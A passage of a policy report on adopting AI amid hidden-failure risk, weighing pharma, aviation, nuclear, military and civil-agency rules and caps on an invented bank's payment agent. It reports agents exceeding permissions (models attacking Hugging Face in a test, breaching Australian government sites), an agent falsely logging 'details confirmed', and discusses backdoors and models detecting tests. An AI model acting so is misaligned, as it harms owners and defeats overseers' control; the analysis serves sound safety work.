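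Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a failure in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used AI to classify the seriousness of departures from its manufacturing procedures, and its quality team approved each classification. When the company compared several months of results, it found that no incident at one packaging site had been rated high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". When those words were missing, it rated incidents as medium or low, even when they were serious. One consultant's account can't show how common this problem is, but it illustrates how reviewers who see only one case at a time can approve a series of plausible errors.

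The draft allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. This is stricter than requiring only a signature, but monitoring does not remove all the limits of human review.

Pharmaceutical Online reported on 4 November 2026 that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft. The draft had attracted about 1,300 comments, and the EMA had expected to finish it by the end of the year. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents opposed a flat ban on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use.

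The regulators are reconsidering the ban. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page on its June and July workshop, lists questions about whether guardrails could make generative AI acceptable in critical uses. The agency asked experts what evidence would show that a guardrail works, how it would stay effective after an update, and whether no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough for some critical decisions.

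### What the rules ask about deliberate or triggered misbehaviour

Most of these rules address whether a model is accurate on representative patients or products, and whether it stays accurate. None of the ten headings in the joint FDA and EMA principles mentions tampering or deception, and a company could follow all ten principles without ever searching for a backdoor.

The draft Annex 22 would help in some ways. PIC/S wants controls that detect any unauthorised change to a model after testing. These would reveal that an attacker had replaced the model in the factory, but not that one had poisoned its training data. Manufacturers would also have to keep the test data away from the people who train the model, so that nobody can train it to pass that test. They would have to review which features of the data led to each decision. That review might have revealed the misplaced reliance on the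 word "sterile", but it would not reveal a trigger that is missing from the test data.

Another proposed safeguard is to have a model mark a case as "undecided" when its confidence is low. This catches cases where the model is uncertain, but a backdoored model may be entirely confident in the wrong answer. The draft does not require testers to provoke bad behaviour, look for planted triggers or check whether a model can detect that it is being tested. These omissions matter less while the draft excludes language models from critical uses. If the final version allows language models in those uses, it will need to require these tests.

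The EMA asked experts how manufacturers should manage uses in which a deficiency is hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. It also asked whether Annex 22 should cover tampering or whether existing rules on computer systems already do. Manufacturers do not yet have an agreed method for answering these questions.

### When delay costs lives

A health service that waits for better evidence may leave patients with worse care in the meantime. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. A hypothetical programme that screens a million women a year would have found about 1,400 more cancers a year if it had achieved MASAI's detection rates from the start. The trial did not measure deaths, so this figure shows that waiting had a downside but not how many lives earlier adoption would have saved. The reduced workload also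 matters because breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University points out.

The argument for deploying a system quickly is much weaker when nobody knows whether it works. A hospital that installed the first Epic model to treat sepsis sooner may have gained little, and staff who trusted it might have been falsely reassured when it gave no alert. A health service can reduce the conflict between speed and evidence by introducing a promising system first in randomly chosen clinics and comparing their results with those of the others. Some patients then benefit early if the system works, and the service still learns whether it does harm.

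Waiting helps only with failures that become apparent over time, such as missed tumours. A hospital whose main remaining concern is a backdoor would do better to scan the model's files or limit what the system can do without a clinician.

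## What aviation, nuclear power, electricity grids and road transport require

An airline cannot wait for a crash to find out whether its flight controls are safe, the way a hospital can wait two years to learn about missed tumours. Where one failure can kill many people, regulators and engineers set a numerical limit in advance on how often it may happen, and the designer has to argue that the system meets that limit before anyone relies on it.

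### Targets too strict to test

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one that could destroy an aircraft, is one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes such failures as so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type.

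Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this limit. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If 400 reactors worldwide only just met that benchmark, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Power grids have a looser target because a shortage is less serious than a meltdown. North American planners commonly aim for enough generating capacity that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years.

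Factories and power stations often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are measured differently for devices that act only when called on and devices that work continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when called on | Chance of dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
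| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the pressure in a power station's boiler rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once every 5,000 years. The safety valve's controller may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is required to work, which puts it in SIL 2. The standard also prescribes how to design and check the software, because programming mistakes do not cause failures at a measurable rate, as wear in a valve does.

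### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers estimate very small probabilities by combining larger ones that they can measure. If each of two pumps fails on one occasion in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in a million. A few thousand trials of each pump can support an estimate that would otherwise take millions of trials of the pair.

Aircraft designers must also follow rules that do not depend on such calculations. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told them to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that the aircraft could still land safely. It listed methods such as adding backup systems and isolating systems from each other, and warned that one method alone was seldom adequate. Grid operators must similarly ensure that the network can survive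 the sudden loss of any one line or generator.

The FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives an example of how to limit latent failures, which stay undetected until something else goes wrong. The usual method for a mechanical part is to inspect it at fixed intervals, but no equivalent inspection can reliably find a backdoor in an AI model.

According to the circular, the FAA exempts emergency slides and lighting from the numerical test because an evacuation can begin in too many ways for anyone to work out how likely each one is. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. This is a useful precedent for AI because it allows a regulator to demand protection against a failure without first settling how likely it is.

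### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks to people so far as is reasonably practicable, even if they already meet numerical limits. Engineers usually call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The law does not set a ratio of cost to risk at which this test is met.

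Suppose a power station lets an AI system control a turbine. Engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 a year and value the harm at £50m. A separate mechanical cut-off would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, preventing £45,000 of expected harm a year. If the cut-off cost £90,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the station should probably still install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If it cost £900,000 a year, or 20 times the benefit, the station would have a good case for refusing.

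That case depends on the estimate of 1 in 1,000. If the possibility of a hidden failure raised the chance of an accident to 1 in 100, and the cut-off still removed nine-tenths of that risk, the expected benefit would be £450,000 a year, and the £900,000 device would cost only twice that. A company that underestimates the risk of hidden failures may wrongly conclude that it can legally omit a precaution.

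The invented bank could apply the same test to its payment agent, although the law does not require it to do so for purely financial losses. Limited deployment costs the bank £2m a year in lost benefit and reduces the worst loss by £350m. On expected value alone, the bank should lift the limits once p, the chance of a serious hidden failure, is below about 0.57 per cent. If it kept the limits until they cost three times the expected loss they prevented, it would lift them only once p was below 0.19 per cent.

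### Failures without a steady rate

Numerical targets work best for failures that occur at a steady rate. Navaie argues that AI alignment lacks the "stationary dynamics" that make a numerical threshold meaningful. A worn bearing is about as likely to fail this week as next week, but a backdoor triggered by a date cannot activate before that date and may be certain to activate when it arrives.

An engineer can still apply the aviation formula to such a failure. Suppose 500 aircraft share an AI controller and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, making 30 million hours. A backdoor in the controller would crash all of them on one day. To keep the average below one crash per billion flight hours, the chance that the backdoor exists must be below about 1 in 17,000. If the designers initially put that chance at 1 per cent, a clean result from an audit that detects 90 per cent of backdoors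 would lower it to about 0.1 per cent, which is still 17 times too high. The average also doesn't show that the fleet would lose either no aircraft or all 500.

Strategic misbehaviour is even harder to express as a rate, because it depends on what the system can recognise about its situation. A thousand hours of simulator testing may provide no evidence of how the system will behave once it can tell that a flight is real.

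Identical copies also undermine redundancy. Take two controllers that each fail on one occasion in 1,000. Engineers allow for shared causes with a fraction β, the proportion of failures that affect both at once. The chance that both fail is roughly

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

where q is the chance that one fails. If β is zero, the pair fails on one occasion in a million. If one failure in ten is shared, it fails on about one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. If both controllers run the same model and receive the same input, β may be close to 1, and the second controller adds almost no protection against a fault in the model. It still helps if a computer chip breaks.

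Having three copies of a model vote on each decision does not solve this, since all three may give the same wrong answer. Using models from different suppliers is better, but they may still fail on the same difficult inputs, as separately written programs can. Models trained on much of the same internet text could also have been trained on the same poisoned documents.

### What aviation regulators say about AI

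The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of machine learning systems cannot rest on traditional design assurance. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains why. In conventional engineering, designers trace each detailed requirement back to something the aircraft needs to do. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because its details are thousands of learned numbers. Tracing helps reviewers spot software that serves no stated purpose, so without it they lose one of their best chances of finding hidden behaviour before a flight.

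The FAA considers the largest challenge to be "innocuity", which means that anything a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. Engineers usually list the ways a component can fail and work out the effects of each, but the FAA acknowledges that they may not be able to identify the abnormal behaviour of a learned system.

The FAA's approach is to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects and move to more critical ones as experience grows. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again, while the FAA regards how to assure learning systems as a research problem. As with the invented bank's limited deployment, starting small gives engineers experience mainly of ordinary faults.

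The FAA also tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm rather than a human colleague, partly so that responsibility stays with the people who built it. This advice is compatible with testing for strategic misbehaviour, because such behaviour does not require human motives.

In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for assuring highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. The work is unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. A joint industry committee had aimed to publish a machine-learning standard in June 2026, according to slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open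 for Comment* page listed no draft policies.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship to the people who use it. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person.
- **Level 2:** it takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
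- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA asks for more evidence the more people rely on an AI system. An AI tool may need no separate approval if somebody independently verifies everything it produces. If its output affects safety and nobody checks it, the tool must meet a qualification standard that matches the risk. The invented bank could make the same distinction between an agent whose payments a clerk confirms and one whose payments go out without confirmation.

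In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and that a second proposal would apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released further draft guidance for comment, extending to Level 3 and reinforcement learning. These documents are not yet settled rules. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different.

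EASA suggests that authorities ask how a supplier protected its training data, whether tests covered unusual conditions, and how the operator would detect unexpected behaviour in service. The question about training data is relevant to backdoors, but EASA does not suggest asking whether a system could recognise that it was being tested.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published shared principles on AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and US NRC, 2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) called the work the first such collaboration between international regulators in its announcement, *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024).

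The regulators classify each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has, but do not say how to quantify the risk. If a failure would be serious but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system, the regulators want a robust verification process because an "unrevealed error" could significantly affect safety. If people do not have time to check it, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage. The regulators also warn that one fault could affect several reactor sites that use the same AI.

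They accept that refusing AI can do harm. Workers who handle radioactive material through a sealed glove box receive a dose of radiation, and a machine could do the work instead. If the machine is unlikely to damage the box, the benefit may clearly outweigh the risk. For some other uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that a company would find it very hard to justify AI.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance that covers electricity companies' use of AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Under the guidance, operators should understand the risks of AI, judge whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. They should not let language models make safety decisions.

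### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Many engineers would reply that operators don't need to know how often an AI fails if the plant's safety doesn't depend on it. The nuclear regulators recommend using the simplest possible technology alongside AI, so that an unknown failure cannot cause harm. In the invented power station, the AI could adjust the turbine for efficiency while a mechanical device shut off the steam whenever the turbine spun too fast. The safety argument would then depend mainly on the device, which engineers can analyse and test. A backdoor in the AI could still waste fuel, but it could destroy the turbine by overspeeding it only if the device also failed.

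Aviation researchers call a related method run-time assurance. A monitor checks the AI's output during operation and hands control to a simpler backup system if the output goes outside set limits. The FAA asks why the backup should not be in charge all the time if it can guarantee safety. One reason may be that the backup is safe but less useful, for example because it can only land at the nearest airport. The FAA also asks how confident engineers can be that the backup guarantees safety.

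This approach works when engineers can define danger in terms a simple device can measure, such as speed, pressure or distance. It works less well when the harm comes from poor judgement. A basic program could block any payment above a limit, but on its own it could not check whether the invented bank's agent had really confirmed a payee's details.

AI can affect safety even when it is not part of a safety system. The nuclear regulators describe a system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown may force the reactor's protection system to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protection system fails once in 10,000 uses. If the AI's advice raises its use from once to three times a year, the yearly chance of failure triples to 3 in 10,000, even though the protection system itself has not changed.

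### Robotaxis

A robotaxi is harder to protect with a simple backup, because no basic device can tell a pedestrian from a shadow and stopping suddenly in traffic may cause a crash. The AI therefore performs much of the safety function itself, so the operating record matters more. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

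Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving was needed to make that comparison. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016 this seemed a reason to doubt that road testing could settle the question before the cars went on sale.

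Commercial fleets can now drive distances of that size. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about the more frequent kinds of crash, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25 per cent chance of causing none.

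Waymo produced the comparison itself, and the result depends on how its researchers chose the human benchmark and adjusted for minor crashes that people never report. The cars had driven mostly on city streets in places with little snow, so the figures do not show how they would perform on icy country roads.

A good overall rate can also hide a situation that the cars repeatedly handle badly. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars drove past stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars, which run the same software, stopped in the streets at about the same time.

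Regulators can use miles driven as evidence only if they can also find out what happened during them, which depends on honest reporting. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

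## How armed forces and government agencies weigh speed against hidden risk

Armed forces have to consider whether someone is deliberately trying to make each AI system they use fail, which robotaxi regulators rarely have to do. A hostile intelligence service has good reason to plant a backdoor in a model that another country's forces will rely on, and it can leave the trigger unused until a war begins. Waiting is also riskier for armed forces than for a bank, because an opponent that adopts useful AI first may win battles with it.

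Outsiders may never hear of a military failure. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that US agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI, but the list leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. In civil government, the people who bear the losses often have no alternative. For example, a veteran cannot claim a pension from another government the way a customer who distrusts a bank's payment agent can change banks.

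### The Pentagon's case for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no figure for either risk. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

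He told officials to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. He named testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles to rapid use. One of the strategy's seven main projects develops AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

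Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, similarly says the department has historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

Hegseth expects the department to learn from failures. That works for faults that users notice, such as a search tool returning the wrong repair manual, but the department would learn nothing from a backdoor until the enemy used it. Hegseth also wants to judge projects by how quickly staff deploy AI, how much they use it and what it does for their missions. A model with an unused backdoor could score well on all three.

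### Testing duties for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that choose their own targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats called it deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

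The directive requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. Engineers must test the weapon again after significant changes, including changes from machine learning. Senior officials generally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but imposed no major new limits.

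Testing against an adaptive adversary comes closer to addressing hidden failure than most civilian rules do. But testers will usually imagine an enemy who jams signals or sets out decoys, not one who has poisoned the training data. Hegseth's strategy does not mention the directive, so it leaves open whether the new board could waive the directive's requirements, many of which are departmental policy rather than statute.

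British defence policy puts the burden of proof on those who want to use an AI system. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns such principles into duties for project teams and makes named senior officers responsible for them. Britain also wants to adopt AI quickly, but a project team cannot meet the standard by arguing that delay would be worse. Nobody yet has a test that could demonstrate that a system will not strategically misbehave.

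### What changed later in 2026

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a planned move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The doctrine suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

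*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders faster adoption of AI, an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

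That last requirement covers backdoors, since anyone who knows the trigger can degrade the system. An agency can bind a supplier by contract, but the supplier may not know that its model contains a backdoor, and the contract doesn't bind the adversary who planted it. The government can therefore meet the requirement only as well as its scanners and audits can detect backdoors. The requirement is more effective against unannounced updates, because for those it amounts to version pinning.

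Critics doubt that the other safeguards will restrain agencies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Commanders know the most about how their forces use a system, but they also have the strongest reasons to want it quickly.

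The expansion continued into December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also called for models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". In February this led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which would not allow the Pentagon to use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

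Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The company was willing to let Claude support intelligence analysis and planning, where people would still make the final decisions. The Pentagon replied that it did not plan either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, but that the law and military commanders, not a private company, should set the limits.

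The two sides therefore disagreed less about what a model could do at the time than about who should decide when it was ready to do more. Anthropic knows more about how Claude was trained and where it fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the operations and fears a model that stops helping during one. To a commander, a refusal that appears only in combat is a hidden failure. But "any lawful use" determines only whether the Pentagon may use a model for a task, not whether the model is reliable enough for it.

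The June memorandum strengthened the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations says observers largely see this as a response to the dispute. But a supplier that fears losing its contracts may be slower to report that its model is unfit for a particular task.

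### One model, two uses

Suppose an army buys one language model and uses it for two purposes. Staff officers use it to search maintenance records and old reports, and a targeting aid uses it to identify enemy vehicles in drone pictures and recommend which to attack. The army estimates a 1 per cent chance that the model contains a backdoor that an enemy will use within the year. The loss figures include a value for lives.

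| | Document search | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | £4m | £50m |
| Loss from a serious hidden failure | £40m | £10bn |
| Break-even probability | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected result at p = 1% | £3.6m | −£50m |
| Possible failure | Leaves out reports that contain a certain phrase | Ignores enemy vehicles painted with a certain pattern |
| Outside check | Repeat some searches with an ordinary keyword tool | Compare recommendations with other sensors and separate analysts |

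The army should accept the search tool and refuse the targeting aid, although both use the same model and have the same chance of a backdoor. A clean audit could change the decision on the targeting aid only if the audit's detection rate was above about 50 per cent. At the 35 per cent suggested earlier for a general audit, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only to 0.65 per cent. At 60 per cent, it lowers the chance to 0.4 per cent, and the aid has an expected gain of about £10m.

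The formal rules may not reflect this difference. If an officer approves each target, the aid could count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or only as planning software. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that propose courses of action. The officer's approval also doesn't solve the problem with the painted vehicles, because the aid never shows them to her as targets.

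If officers start using the search tool to check whether a building is still a barracks, a missing report could lead them to attack what is now a school. The army would then have to judge the search tool by the same potential losses as the targeting aid.

### Whether a rival's progress justifies more risk

A country at risk of war loses something by refusing a useful weapon, and the calculation should include that loss. Suppose going without the targeting aid for a year would give a rival an advantage that costs the invented army another £50m. The aid is then worth £100m a year compared with refusal, and its break-even probability doubles to 1 per cent, so competition justifies accepting more risk.

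But competition also increases the risk. A rival can wait to use a backdoor until the first day of an attack, when losing its targeting aid would harm the army most. If this doubles the loss to £20bn, the break-even probability returns to 0.5 per cent. Competition also gives the rival a reason to plant the backdoor. If that raises p from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected loss is £400m, four times the benefit.

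The strength of this reply depends on the kind of failure. A rival's intentions don't make silent errors more common, though a rival that discovers one may exploit it. Competition is therefore a reasonable argument for adopting a search tool that sometimes misses a document, but a much weaker one for adopting weapons that might contain a backdoor. The Trump administration has accepted part of this reasoning. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the June memorandum as an attempt to speed up adoption and to protect AI from foreign theft and manipulation.

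Supporters of speed argue, with good reason, that waiting helps only if the army learns something. Taylor and colleagues' blue team still misjudged most of its models after 240 person-hours, about a week's work for six people. The Pentagon's 30-day target leaves time for an audit of that size, and another six months of the same tests might add little. Replacing models often could also remove an old backdoor before the enemy uses it, though each replacement could bring a new one. Poor tests are a better reason to limit what a model controls than to deploy it everywhere quickly.

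When one country tests less to keep up with a rival, it can also give the rival a reason to test less. If both do so, both end up with less reliable weapons and neither gains an advantage. A rival's announcement that it has deployed AI does not show that the AI works, and falling behind a rival whose systems are faulty may do little harm.

### Rules for civil agencies

Civil agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum also promotes faster adoption but requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's access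 to a job.

For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, monitor it for harm, train its operators and provide a fail-safe. It must also offer people a way to appeal and give feedback. An appeal can help expose a hidden failure, because a person who lost a benefit may know that the stated reason is false. This works only if the agency gives that person a reason and somewhere to send the complaint.

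The agency also writes an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on people, and the findings of an independent reviewer. An official then formally accepts the remaining risk. The process resembles a small safety case, but the official does not have to state how likely a hidden failure is.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of these practices in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground lets urgency outweigh evidence, much as Hegseth does, but someone has to justify the waiver for a particular system.

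Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said it had proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for two of its uses.

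Executive Order 14434, the source of the OCC's term "Super Intelligence", has not changed these duties. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that agencies do not have to change earlier documents, so M-25-21 still applies. Under the order, the president's science adviser must also propose a new legal definition by late November. If Congress adopted one, laws that use the current definition could cover different systems.

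How agencies interpret "principal basis" matters more. In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued guidance that reduced the number of hiring tools agencies treat as high-impact. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, OPM generally does not count résumé-screening AI as high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and does not rely solely on the AI's summary.

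Suppose 500 people apply for a post and the AI recommends 20. An official who reads only those 20 applications would miss a bias against applicants from one college, because the applicants it harmed are among the 480 nobody read. Reading all 500 for ten minutes each would take about 83 hours and cancel most of the time saved by using the AI. The official could instead read the 20 and a random sample of the rest, which would probably expose a bias that affects many applicants but not one that affects only a few.

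Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A department therefore cannot exempt a résumé screener by adding a human reviewer, although the reviewer might still approve whatever the system recommends.

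## Limiting the system's authority, watching it and deciding when to stop

A department that keeps the final decision with a person limits the harm a faulty system can do, even though it hasn't learned whether the system is faulty. The hypothetical bank can limit its payment agent's authority in the same way. These limits lower L, the loss if a serious hidden failure occurs, whereas an audit lowers p, the chance of such a failure.

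Suppose the bank lets the agent release at most £50m a day on its own, and expects to notice and stop a theft within three days. The worst loss falls from £400m to £150m. Clerks must release anything above the cap, which reduces the yearly benefit from £5m to £4m. The break-even probability rises from 1.25 to 2.67 per cent. If p is 2 per cent, the agent therefore gains the bank £1m a year on average without an audit. The table compares these loose limits with full deployment and with the tight limits considered earlier, which had a £3m benefit and a £50m worst loss.

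| Version | Break-even probability | Expected result, no audit | Expected result, audit with 60% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 1.25% | −£3m | £1.74m |
| Loose limits | 2.67% | £1m | £2.75m |
| Tight limits | 6% | £2m | £2.56m |

The last column excludes the audit's cost and assumes that the bank refuses any agent the audit flags. Compared with unaudited full deployment, loose limits alone add £4m and the audit alone adds £4.74m, but together they add only £5.75m because both reduce the same expected loss. Without an audit, the tight limits are best. The loose limits are better than the tight limits only if the audit detects more than about half of faulty agents.

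The bank should therefore refuse the agent if p is above 6 per cent, use the tight limits if p is between 1 and 6 per cent, use the loose limits if p is between 0.4 and 1 per cent, and deploy it fully only if p is below 0.4 per cent.

### Permissions, caps and reversible payments

The simplest limit is to withhold any permission the task does not require. The hypothetical agent's fault stayed hidden because the agent could write "details confirmed" in the log. The agent cannot fabricate that entry if the telephone system alone can make it, and only after a call has taken place. The bank must pay for the engineering work, and someone must revise the permissions whenever the job changes.

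Limits on access usually fail because permissions expand over time. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees keep their old access rights when they change roles. They suggest that an AI system could also persuade a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it needs this to do its work. The manager may find the request hard to refuse, since the claim will sometimes be true.

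Agents may also be more likely to exceed their permissions when they cannot complete a task. OpenAI found this when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, which its models carried out during a test of their hacking ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. At the invented bank, an agent could similarly get stuck on an invoice whose payee never answers the telephone. Letting the agent return such invoices to a clerk takes some staff time but removes a reason to break the rule.

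A daily cap on the total value of payments can make a theft that would have taken a morning take days, but some legitimate payments will have to wait for a clerk. A limit on the size of each payment causes less delay but is easier to evade, because an attacker can split a theft into many small payments. Banks can also mistakenly set a separate cap for each copy of an agent. If 300 copies are each allowed to release £1m a day, a fault they share can still lose £300m in a day.

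The payment system has to enforce the cap. Aviv Nahum, the head of a security company, says this year's incidents show an old lesson, that nobody should make a system responsible for containing itself (quoted in Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

The bank can make payments to new accounts easier to reverse by holding the money for 24 hours before sending it. Payees wait an extra day, and some customers may lose discounts for prompt payment. The delay prevents losses only if somebody checks the payment against independent records in the meantime.

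### How well people review an agent's work

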